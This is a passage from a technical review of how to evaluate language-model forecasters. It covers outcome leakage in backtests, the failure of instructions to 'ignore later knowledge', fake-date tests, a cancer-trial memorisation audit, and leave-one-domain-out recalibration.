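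The safest dividing date is the model's release date, since fixed weights cannot contain anything later. The evaluator still has to check the standing instructions and turn off any unscreened search. Splitting at release leaves very few questions to test on. By late 2026, Anthropic's current models had stated cutoffs as late as June of that year. For a model released in October 2026, an evaluator in early December has only two months of outcomes, and the rule about verifiable answers excludes every question with a later deadline.

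Comparing several models makes the shortage of questions worse, because a shared set can include only questions from after the latest of the models' training cutoffs. *WorldReasoner* (2026) describes removing a question only for the models whose training data might cover it. This keeps more questions, but the models' scores then come from different sets, and differences in base rates between those sets make the scores harder to compare.

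### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Because so few clean questions are available, some researchers use older ones and tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works. They compared this *simulated ignorance* with *true ignorance*, in which the events happened after the model was trained.

They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus (one passage of the paper has 470). They report that 201 resolved before the earliest of the nine models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The models answered with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was before any of the questions resolved. They then subtracted the average Brier score on the earlier questions from the average on the later ones. If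 the instruction worked, this gap should be close to zero.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap, but the share varied by subject. In business it closed 91%, leaving a difference of about 0.01 in Brier score, while in politics and geopolitics it closed only 33% and left about 0.11. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress because these events appear so often in the training data.

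The three models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning had a larger remaining gap than the other six (0.086 against 0.064). Asking for written reasoning did not help either group. The written reasoning made no reference to later events in 98.8% of cases for the reasoning models and 98.2% for the others, so an evaluator who checked only the explanations would have concluded that the instruction had worked.

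Li, Wang and colleagues checked whether the later questions were harder by looking at the Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. The crowd's Brier score was 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, which suggests that the two sets were similarly difficult to forecast when they opened. However, the models were instructed to answer every question as if it were January 2023. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would be forecasting at most about 16 months ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones, and would probably do worse on the later ones for that reason alone. Some of the 52% may come from this difference in horizon.

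A second comparison avoids the problem by giving the same questions to two models with different cutoffs. Li, Wang and colleagues used questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (September 2024) but before that of DeepSeek-V3.2, which they give as January 2025. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.204 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 0.136.

Using the same questions for both models controls for difficulty, base rate and period, and the horizon was one to three months for both. General ability does not seem to explain DeepSeek's advantage, because DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions that came after both cutoffs, at 0.23 against 0.21. If that difference reflects ability, DeepSeek's advantage from its later cutoff was roughly 0.09 (0.068 + 0.02). Part of this may be recency, since its training data also contained more legitimate background from shortly before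 the events. With only two models, some other difference between them could also matter.

The cutoffs are uncertain. The paper's list of models gives December 2024 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but the comparison gives January 2025. If December is right, some of the questions may have been new to DeepSeek as well, in which case the average understates the benefit of having seen an answer. The main experiment has a similar problem. One example of a question from after the cutoffs is whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025, but the model answering it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a listed cutoff of January 2025. Such errors would tend to shrink the measured gap, so the conclusion that the instruction fails still holds, but the 52% figure is less exact than it looks.

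### Why the instruction fails

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports an earlier experiment that helps locate the failure. The experiment instructed three models to answer questions as if their knowledge ended at some past date. The instruction worked in 82.5% of cases when a question asked directly about something that had changed after that date, such as who was president, but in only 19.2% when the later event just influenced the answer. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff of 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, but models tended to answer 2021. The question does not mention the pandemic, so there is no obvious fact to leave out, yet the delay still affects the answer. Most forecasting questions are of this second kind, because many later events bear on each one.

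In that experiment, reasoning models did much better than others on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them, against about 15% for DeepSeek-V3. This result need not conflict with the larger gaps that Li, Wang and colleagues found for reasoning models, because the two tests measure different things. The earlier test offered two answers and counted any switch after the instruction as a success, so a model could succeed by working out which answer fit the pretence. Producing a probability unaffected by knowledge of the outcome is harder, since there is no single correct figure to aim for.

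Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried better instructions. They told the model to restate its supposed cutoff in a sentence, then recall some relevant facts from before it, with dates, before answering. On the indirect questions, under a stricter rule that required the correct answer, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Just asking the model to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because longer reasoning brings up more of the later facts. Even the best instructions failed on about a third of these questions, which is too many for a backtest.

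### Fake dates

This problem matters particularly to macroeconomists because they have decades of past data for testing a forecasting model, but only a few months of data from after any new model's release. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) introduces a check that does not require knowing what happened. The check uses two prompts with identical economic figures. One contains the true date, for example May 2005, along with US interest rates, growth and inflation at that time, and a request for a forecast of the interest rate a year later. The other moves the whole scenario to February 2030. Both include an instruction to use no knowledge from after May 2002, apart from the figures supplied. If the model follows this instruction, the two prompts should produce the same spread of forecasts, because the figures are the same and the date carries no usable information.

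Eliseev and Seleznev ran this test on three open-weight models, from Moonshot, Qwen and DeepSeek. They asked for forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth at 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. No model passed on any of the three variables. The largest differences came around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008 (growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%) and the true date, the models mostly treated the date as the start of a recession and forecast low values. With the fake date, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation. DeepSeek's explanations for the true date often sounded sensible and contained no forbidden fact, so only the comparison exposed the date's influence.

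A second version starts the forbidden period at the forecast date instead of three years before it. This version cannot isolate leakage, because a difference between the two prompts could also come from the model's legitimate knowledge of conditions at the time. The models failed this version too. In one case, Qwen's model referred to the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 when forecasting inflation from August 2008.

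Failing the test is strong reason to suspect a leak, but it isn't proof, because a model might respond to the date itself for reasons unrelated to later events. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing various future dates with each other, using a cutoff close to the models' release. The differences were usually much smaller, although Qwen's growth forecasts changed with the season. Passing would not prove that a model was free of leaks either, since the same later knowledge could affect both forecasts. The test also doesn't estimate how much accuracy the leaks add. However, it needs no outcomes, so evaluators could run it on questions that have not resolved.

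### Making a model forget

If instructions are not enough, researchers can try to alter the model or its output. The surest method is to train only on text from before the chosen date, as He, Lv and colleagues (2025) do in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, but training a leading model this way for every date of interest is too expensive. Ordinary *unlearning*, which removes chosen facts from a trained model, also requires a separate version of the model for each date in a backtest, because a fact from 2020 is forbidden in a forecast dated 2019 but is legitimate evidence in one dated 2021. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) makes this objection to unlearning in stock-market tests, where every model would need separate treatment for each company on each date.

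Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model as it is and correct its output with two small ones. They train one small model on the material to forget and the other on material to keep. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate a score, and the method changes the large model's score to

large model's score + α × (score from the "keep" model − score from the "forget" model),

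where α sets the strength of the correction. Words that are likely only in light of the forbidden material lose points. The method greatly reduced a Google model's recall of company mergers, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. But hiding particular mergers is easier than hiding everything that followed from a pandemic, and somebody has to decide what goes into the material to forget. Merchant and Levy also found the method sensitive to formatting. If the small models expect an answer to be laid out differently, the correction can turn into noise.

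*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains a model to respect a different cutoff date in every question. The model has to list its evidence with dates. In each round of training, it writes several answers to the same question. If any answer cites evidence from after the cutoff, the whole group is rewarded only for avoiding such evidence. Accuracy counts only when none of the answers cites any. Across three tasks and two models, the share of cited claims from after the cutoff fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

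A model can make fewer forbidden citations while its memory still affects its answers, as the clean explanations in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* showed. In one of Zhang and Stadie's tasks, the models ranked five companies by their stock returns over the next six months, on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation with the true ranking. After training, the two models scored 0.625 and 0.630 on periods that their original training data covered. On cases from after both cutoffs, the untrained versions scored 0.476 and 0.497, about what random ranking would give. Zhang and Stadie take the difference as evidence of real forecasting skill. But the higher scores correspond to a rank correlation of about 0.25 with future returns, which would be remarkable for a forecaster using only public information, so some remaining memory of what happened seems at least as likely an explanation. The published comparison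 tests only the untrained models on the later cases, and running the trained ones on them would help settle the question.

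## What the drop after a knowledge cutoff measures

Language models tend to score worse on questions about events after their knowledge cutoff than on questions about earlier events. Some or all of this drop may occur because a model remembers answers to some of the earlier questions. An unresolvable question has no published answer to remember. To use the drop as a measure of how much worse a forecaster gets on unfamiliar questions, an evaluator interested in unresolvable questions therefore has to work out how much of it comes from memory.

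### Five years of daily questions

The best-known measurements come from Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates questions from each day's news. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used 31,510 of its questions, covering January 2020 to December 2024. For each day, their software selected six news articles, and a GPT model wrote two true-or-false and two multiple-choice questions about each article, as if the events had not happened yet. Another model graded the questions on seven criteria, including whether anybody could have known the answer beforehand, and the software dropped questions that scored below 13 out of 14.

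Eight models answered from memory alone. Between the start and the end of the period, their average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on four-option multiple-choice questions. Dai and colleagues report these falls relative to the starting accuracy, as 21.55% and 11.33%.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the decline also appears in newer work. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tested models on events from May to August 2025, after the models' release, and their accuracy and Brier scores gradually worsened from month to month. A loss of memorized answers cannot explain that decline, because the models had no answers memorized for any of those months.

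If lost memory were the main cause of the drop in Daily Oracle, each model's accuracy should fall fastest after its own cutoff. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fits this pattern, declining by about 4% a year before its April 2023 cutoff and 19% a year afterwards. But its accuracy on true-or-false questions declined by 6% a year before the cutoff and only 2% a year afterwards. Dai and colleagues give cutoffs for five of the models. Across the two question types, the trend was worse after the cutoff in only six of the ten comparisons. On multiple-choice questions, all the models began to decline faster around September 2021, whatever their cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suspect that training data contains unusually large amounts of text from before that date.

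Some of the fall is unrelated to knowledge, because Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Mixtral-8x7B refused 14–28% of the time, and by 2024 it was getting only 36% of the true-or-false questions right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Leaving out this model and its smaller relative, Mistral-7B, reduces the average fall in true-or-false accuracy between 2020 and 2024 from 11.9 to 9.5 percentage points.

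When models could read five relevant articles published before the event, their accuracy often improved but still fell over time. Dai and colleagues also gave them the article that contained the answer. Accuracy then approached 90%, yet most models still did worse on later questions. Models given the answer don't need to remember or predict it, so something else must have changed. Dai and colleagues suggest that the models' grasp of current language was out of date. The questions may also have changed, especially as GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 as the question writer in autumn 2024.

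Paleka and colleagues question whether the benchmark measures forecasting at all. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on Daily Oracle's earlier questions and gave it no news. It answered up to 80% of the later multiple-choice questions correctly, more than any of Dai and colleagues' models did in any year. The wording must therefore give away many of the answers. With a newer question writer and better instructions, the figure fell to 55%, still more than twice the rate expected from guessing. If these hints stayed equally strong, they would raise accuracy in every year without causing a decline, but if they weakened over time, accuracy would fall even if the models' forecasting ability stayed the same.

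### Stale knowledge and changing questions

Even a model that remembers no answers can do worse as time passes, because its background knowledge goes out of date. A model trained up to 2023 may not know who leads a country in 2025, which makes the country's next election harder to forecast.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* describes an experiment that isolates staleness. The researchers trained a small model on web text from each year and measured how well it predicted text from every other year. They then subtracted the error of the model trained on the test year from each model's error, so that years with unusually difficult text would not distort the comparison. The remaining error grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years, and was larger when the test text came after the training text than when it came before. This fits the paper's other finding, that recent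 scores predict a model's later scores better than old ones do. However, the experiment measured how well models predict text, and a model could get worse at that without getting equally worse at forecasting.

Scores can also change with the date because the questions get easier or harder. The same paper tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on two sets of dated questions. The models scored higher on later questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, but lower on later questions about which papers scientists cite. The news questions all come from long before the models' training ended, so neither lost memory nor staleness explains why the later ones were easier.

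### Four false alarms

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) divides a backtest score into three parts. *Skill* is the forecasting ability that the evaluator wants to measure. *Recency* is legitimate knowledge that varies with distance from the cutoff, and its decline is called staleness. *Leakage* is information about outcomes that the model memorised in training. Recency and leakage are hard to separate because both improve scores on questions from before the cutoff.

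The usual test for leakage compares scores before and after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this test on five models that could not have seen any of the answers. They took market questions from ForecastBench that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff and scored every forecast as

(c − y)² − (p − y)²,

where c is the crowd's forecast, p is the model's and y is the outcome. A positive score means that the model beat the crowd. They then divided each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so an auditor using the usual test would have accused all four of leaking. These are large differences, at least twice the gap in Brier score between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters in October 2025.

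The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, passed, but it had the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant. They conclude that recency produced the false alarms, because a longer period includes a greater range of distances from the cutoff. But a change in the questions could have had the same effect. For instance, if the crowd forecast less well on the older questions, it would have been easier for every model to beat. The common period does little to settle which explanation is right. MiniMax-M3 was only weeks past its cutoff when the period began and GPT-5 was about a year and a half past, yet their results were statistically indistinguishable.

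### Why more questions do not help

Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot reveal how much a model benefits from leakage. Let x be a measure of a question's difficulty, such as the crowd's forecast, and let g be the time from the cutoff to the question's resolution, which is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. The model's average Brier score is then

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g).

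Here m₀ is the score the model would get from legitimate information alone, and L is the improvement from leakage. Leakage is zero for questions from after the cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie assume that it does not make scores worse on earlier questions. They define the *inflation*, B, as the average of L over questions from before the cutoff.

After the cutoff, m and m₀ are the same, so the evaluator observes m₀ directly. Before the cutoff, the evaluator observes only the difference between m₀ and L. Any value of m₀ between m and 1, the worst possible Brier score, fits the data equally well if L makes up the difference. The inflation can therefore be anywhere in the range

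0 ≤ B ≤ E(1 − m | g < 0).

If a model averages 0.15 before the cutoff, its inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Collecting more data does not narrow this range, as with the missing answers to unresolved questions.

The top of this range is implausible, since without leakage the model would have to be certain and wrong about everything. A modest assumption narrows the range a great deal: without leakage, the model would do at least as well as someone who always says 50%. Its legitimate score is then no worse than 0.25, and the inflation is at most 0.10. But the narrower range still includes zero, and an inflation of 0.10 would be very large.

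The theorem also means that a model with no drop at its cutoff may still have memorised answers. Suppose the earlier questions are harder and, without leakage, the model would score 0.22 on them and 0.18 on the later ones. Leakage that lowered the first score by 0.04 would make the two equal. To detect the leakage, the evaluator needs another way to find out what the model would have scored without it. Li and colleagues found that telling the model to ignore later events removes only part of the benefit of leakage, so that instruction does not provide the missing score.

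### The value of half a memory

A model need not remember an outcome perfectly to gain a lot from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage pulls the forecast some fraction w of the way from its honest value, h, toward the outcome:

p = (1 − w)h + wy.

The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score falls from b₀ = (h − y)² to (1 − w)²b₀. The improvement is

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w).

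With w = 0.5, the factor w(2 − w) is 0.75, so a model that moves halfway toward the right answer gets 75% of the benefit of knowing it outright. With w = 0.3, it gets 51%.

Suppose an event happened, and a model with no memory of the outcome would have given it a 40% chance, for a Brier score of 0.36. A partial memory of the outcome raises the forecast to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09. If the forecast would already have been 90%, the same partial memory lowers the score by less than 0.01. Leakage therefore improves scores most on questions the model would otherwise have forecast badly.

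To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie leaked outcomes to one of two copies of a Qwen model. Both copies got further training on the same material, including invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's reports stated the outcomes. Each question had between 0 and 64 reports. With no reports, the two copies scored about the same. The copy trained on the outcomes scored about 0.01 better with one report and 0.063 better with 64. The gain with 64 reports ranged from 0.010 on the easiest questions to 0.128 on the hardest.

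The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error for seven of ten groups of questions. On the hardest questions it predicted too much improvement, apparently because the model absorbed less of the leaked information there. The formula also assumes that leaked information always points toward the right answer, but the model's memory can be wrong.

### Two ways to measure leakage

Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to estimate what a model would have scored without leakage. The first is to check for a sudden change in the model's error at the cutoff. Background knowledge should become stale gradually, whereas memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a jump there suggests leakage. This method, called a *regression discontinuity* design, requires an accurate cutoff date and enough questions on both sides. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff, where there may be less of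 it because websites have had little time to report the latest outcomes before training ends.

The second method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the model with a leak-free one. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it, while a leak-free model scores 0.19 and 0.22 on the same questions. The first model's score worsens by 0.08 and the second's by 0.03. If performance without leakage changed equally for both, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.05, and the first model's corrected score before the cutoff is 0.17.

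The second model need not be as good as the first, but the passage of time has to affect its performance in the same way. A weak model may be unable to use recent background knowledge, so it loses little as that knowledge becomes stale. Comparing the first model with such a model makes ordinary staleness look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie estimated leakage of 0.020 when they compared one of the Qwen models with GPT-5, and 0.055 when they compared it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, although neither estimate was statistically significant.

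On the copies with planted leaks, the first method found a jump of 0.052 at the right date, but the actual average benefit was 0.024. Part of the discrepancy arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the copy exposed to them lean toward "no" on all questions. This made its forecasts worse on later questions, where "yes" was more common, and so enlarged the jump.

Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps at the cutoffs of four commercial models, using models from other companies for comparison, and found none that was significant. The comparison with GPT-5 also found no significant evidence of leakage in five commercial models. But these tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11, at least twice the average benefit of the planted leaks, so they could easily have missed a leak as small as the planted ones.

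One test did find a drop that is probably leakage. It compared GPT-5.5 with two related OpenAI models, using forecasts that ForecastBench had kept from before the events, which cannot contain leaks. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with an interval from 0.057 to 0.124. However, only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and a test at an arbitrary date in April 2026 also gave a significant jump, of 0.030. The method worked as expected on programming problems, where there was already evidence of leakage. For both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of problems solved fell by about nine percentage points at the model's own cutoff and at no other date tested.

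### The same papers, asked about differently

The way questions are written can affect whether a drop appears. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step problems from theorems in mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. On average, eight models with different cutoffs scored 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from papers posted after their cutoffs.

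They then made a fill-in-the-blank test from the abstracts of 400 of these papers. All three models they tested did worse on abstracts from after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. For three other models, tested on abstracts from an earlier collection of papers, the drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points.

Filling in a missing phrase and solving a problem are very different tasks, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. Zhang and colleagues ran two further experiments that changed the wording but kept the answers the same. They had a model rewrite 400 programming problems, and the clear drop on the original problems disappeared. They did the same with multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini's drop shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 2.7 to 0.6, while GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.0 to a gain of 2.8.

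To find out why, they used a model with public training data and chose 40 papers from that data. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of rewritten problems. Rewriting seems to make it harder for a model to connect a question with its training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore point out that the absence of a drop is not evidence that the training data were clean.

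Having a language model write the questions does not always hide leakage, since one wrote Daily Oracle's questions too. How closely a question resembles the original text probably matters more. A question about who will win an election can be worded almost like the news report of the result. A question about whether the winner's party will pass its first budget on time requires the model to reason from what it remembers. An evaluator who changes the style of question at the dividing date could create a drop or conceal one.

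### Cancer trials

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Camilla Fezzi's November 2026 audit, shows how these problems combine in a real forecasting task. Fezzi asked four language models how likely each of 675 large cancer trials was to run to completion. About a quarter had stopped early. She used AUC as the main measure and treated completed trials as the positive cases.

A natural way to check for memory is to group the trials by when their results appeared in the public registry. If language models do just as well on the newest results, they may not be relying on memory. Some decline might only mean that newer trials are harder to forecast, so the evaluator could compare the language models with a conventional statistical model that has never read anything about the trials. In Fezzi's data, the language models do not seem to be relying on memory. The statistical model's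 AUC fell from 0.789 on trials with results posted by 2022 to 0.550 on those from 2025 onwards, more than any language model's did.

This reassurance is false. Results usually appear about a year after a trial finishes, so even the newest group contained old outcomes. Every trial had finished collecting its main data before the June 2026 cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the four models, and all but one had done so before GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. The models' training data could therefore have included outcomes from both sides of the split.

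The statistical model declined for an unrelated reason. The registry first lists how many patients a trial plans to enrol and later replaces this with the actual number. Trials that stop early have usually enrolled fewer patients, so the updated number helps to predict the outcome. Among trials with the oldest results, median enrolment was 63 for stopped trials and 311 for completed ones. Among those with the newest results, the stopped trials had run for longer before stopping, and their median was 358, compared with 229 for completed trials, so low enrolment no longer indicated that a trial had stopped. Without enrolment figures, the statistical model's AUC over all 675 trials was 0.556, close to chance. Claude's AUC stayed between 0.886 and 0.915 in all three age groups, as one would expect if it remembered old and new trials equally well.

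Fezzi tested memory directly by showing the models a trial's design without its title, enrolment or registry number, then asking whether they recognised the trial and what its registry number was. Nobody could work out the eight-digit number from the design. Claude gave exactly the right number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 46% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 43%. Claude got 66% right for the trials with the newest results.

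Asking the models whether they recognised each trial was much less informative, because they said yes 89–99% of the time. Models can also wrongly deny knowing something. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example from finance in which GPT-5 denied knowing a figure and then stated it correctly.

Claude had an AUC of 0.887 when given only a trial's title and number, almost as good as the 0.899 it had with the full design. But 30% of the trials it recalled as having stopped early had in fact been completed, and for DeepSeek the figure was 53%. Zhang and Stadie's formula does not account for such false memories, which would make some forecasts worse.

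### Trials that finished after the cutoff

For a cleaner test, Fezzi found 136 other cancer trials that the registry first listed as completed or stopped on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff. Fezzi gave the models each trial's record as it stood before that change, without enrolment figures. The table gives the models' AUCs. The last two columns split the trials by whether the change came before or after Claude's cutoff.

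| Model | 675 older trials | All 136 newer trials | 93 from December 2025 to June 2026 | 43 from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.622 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.547 | 0.634 |

All four models did much worse on the newer trials. Claude's AUC of 0.722, with an interval from 0.636 to 0.804, is still clearly better than chance, but Gemini's and DeepSeek's results are not. Claude could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials, and it did better on the 43 that it could not have seen, so the 0.177 drop in its AUC does not reliably measure how much memory helped.

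The newer trials differ from the older ones in other ways. The older sample includes only trials with published results. Some of the newer trials had collected their main data years before the registry recorded an ending. Most of the newer trials that stopped after June 2026 did so for reasons such as funding or a sponsor's decision, which may be hard to foresee from a trial's design. So part of the drop probably comes from harder questions. AUC does not measure calibration, so the drop does not show how much the models' probabilities need correcting.

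Fezzi also tested for memory by using the models' different cutoffs. If remembered outcomes gave Claude its advantage over GPT-5.5, that advantage should be largest on the 93 trials that only Claude could have seen. Claude's advantage was 0.010 on those trials and 0.237 on the 43 trials that neither model could have seen. The interval for the difference between these two advantages excludes zero. Two similar comparisons involving Gemini show differences in the same direction, but their intervals include zero.

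These results are weaker than they look because only nine of the 43 trials stopped early. AUC compares each of those nine with the completed trials, so moving one stopped trial from the bottom of a model's ranking to the top could change its AUC by 0.11. All three comparisons use the same nine trials, so they don't independently confirm each other. Models may also have read little about outcomes from the last months before their cutoffs. Fezzi concludes that memory does not explain the differences between the models, but does not rule out that it affects their forecasts. That seems right, and the identifier test is much stronger evidence that the models know the older trials.

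### What applies to unresolvable questions

A model cannot remember an outcome that nobody has recorded, so an evaluator should exclude the loss of remembered outcomes from any estimate for unresolvable questions. In the earlier example, the model's Brier score worsened from 0.12 to 0.20, and leakage accounted for 0.05 of the change. Correcting for leakage raises the starting score to 0.17, so only the remaining 0.03 might carry over to unresolvable questions. Even that amount is uncertain, because it combines staleness with any change in the questions.

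Staleness affects some unresolvable questions but not others. A model forecasting the next century will lack more and more of the relevant background as the years pass, though Daily Oracle's five years of data are weak evidence about decades. But if the question is how the US economy would have done in the 1990s under a different president, the relevant background was in the training data, so the model's knowledge is no staler than it was for the source questions. A split by date therefore gives almost no evidence of how well the model will do on such a question.

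Memorized outcomes can still distort the recalibration map. Suppose a well-calibrated model, without memory of the outcomes, would give 70% to each of 100 source questions, and 70 of the events happen. If it has partly memorized every outcome, it gives 85% to those 70 events and 35% to the other 30. All the events at 85% happened and none of those at 35% did, so the model looks underconfident. A map fitted to these answers would push its forecasts toward 0% and 100%. On an unresolvable question, where the model has no memorized outcome, the map would turn a well-calibrated 85% into near-certainty.

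Real models may need the opposite correction, toward less confidence. Zhang and Stadie fitted a temperature to Qwen3.5's forecasts on 168 uncertain questions that they treated as free of leakage. The best value was 8, the highest they allowed, which turns a forecast of 90% into 57%. A correction fitted to questions whose answers the model remembers could miss much of that overconfidence. Source questions should therefore date from after the model's cutoff, even when the split is by domain or difficulty.

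## Leaving out a whole domain

Splitting questions by date can prevent remembered outcomes from affecting the score, but the questions before and after the date are usually about the same subjects. Unresolvable questions are often about subjects where forecasters get almost no feedback, such as people's private intentions. An evaluator can imitate this lack of feedback by treating a whole subject as if none of its questions had ever resolved.

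### Each domain in turn

A single held-out domain might be unusually easy or hard, so it is better to hold out each one in turn. This procedure, *leave-one-domain-out*, works as follows for K domains:

1. Sort the questions into K domains by a rule fixed in advance, with all the questions about one event in the same domain.
2. Set one domain aside and fit everything on the other K − 1. To choose between methods, such as Platt and temperature scaling, repeat the procedure within those K − 1 domains.
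3. Freeze the system and score it on the domain set aside.
4. Go back to the original forecaster and set aside the next domain, until each has had its turn.
5. Report the mean of the K scores, the worst one and their spread.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 80% to every question in five domains of equal size. The recalibration map replaces 80% with the share of yes answers in the four source domains.

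| Domain left out | Events that happened | Corrected forecast | Error without map | Error with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 70% | 66% | 10 points | 4 points |
| Economics | 72% | 65.5% | 8 points | 6.5 points |
| Sport | 74% | 65% | 6 points | 9 points |
| Technology | 68% | 66.5% | 12 points | 1.5 points |
| Medicine | 50% | 71% | 30 points | 21 points |

The map reduces the mean error from 13.2 points to 8.4, but the error in medicine is still 21 points, and in sport the map increases the error. The standard deviation of the five errors is 7.6 points, almost as large as their mean. Medicine's low rate also pulls down the corrected forecast for other domains whenever medicine is among the source domains. The evaluator has to average the absolute errors, because with a map like this one and domains of equal size, the signed errors always sum to zero (here, 21 points too high in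 medicine and 21 points too low in the other four combined).

The K scores are not independent, because any two sets of source domains share K − 2 domains. They count as at most K observations for predicting what happens in a new domain, however many questions each domain contains.

A forecaster may be poorly calibrated in a held-out domain because it lacked feedback there, or because the domain is hard even with feedback. To separate these causes, the evaluator can fit a second map on some of the held-out domain's own questions and compare the two maps on the rest. The difference between their errors is the *transfer loss*. In the example, a map fitted on medical questions would have corrected 80% to about 50%, so nearly all of the 21-point error is transfer loss. Because the evaluator tests both maps on the same questions, a difference in base rates between domains cannot distort the comparison.

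Fitting K recalibration maps takes a computer seconds, but fine-tuning K models takes far longer. The final training run in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* took about 1,000 H100 GPU-hours, so leaving out each of ten domains in turn would take about 10,000.

### What counts as a domain

Evaluators can divide questions by topic, source or platform. Leaving out a topic tests whether calibration extends to an unfamiliar subject. Leaving out a source, such as a newspaper, mostly tests whether the forecaster depends on a particular style or choice of stories, since other newspapers report the same elections. Leaving out a platform changes the wording, the rules for settling questions and the mix of topics together. According to the same paper, the main platforms all have too many questions about US politics. Polymarket also leans toward cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus toward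 technology, Manifold toward its users' personal lives and Kalshi toward sport. Leaving out Kalshi therefore removes many of the sport questions, but questions about the same US elections may remain in the source group through the other platforms.

Topic labels can be too loose to separate one domain from the rest. Li and colleagues sorted their Polymarket questions into nine categories, but about half of the later questions (745 of 1,502) fell under "other". Leaving out that category would not remove any particular subject. Leaving out politics might not remove all the political questions, because some could be labeled "other".

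The format of the questions may matter more than where they come from. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on three sets of 20,000 questions. One set contained yes-or-no questions from Manifold, another contained open-ended questions written from *Forbes* articles, and the third was an even mix of the two. Training on Manifold questions improved forecasts on another platform, Metaculus, and training on *Forbes* questions raised accuracy on questions from another news outlet, *The Guardian*, from 19.3% to 22.4%.

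The gains from training mostly did not carry over to a different question format. The paper scores open-ended forecasts on a version of the Brier score where higher is better and a forecaster who claims no confidence gets 0. Training on open-ended questions raised the score on the *Guardian* questions from −0.009 to 0.086, but training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. In the other direction, training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on Metaculus. Training on the half-and-half set worked reasonably well on both. An evaluator who expects the target questions to have an unusual format, such as "what would have happened if", should therefore consider holding out a format as well as a subject.

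### Familiarity that a later date does not remove

An evaluator can leave a domain such as medicine out of fine-tuning and recalibration, but usually not out of pretraining. Even if all the questions come from after the knowledge cutoff, the model has still been trained on the subject.

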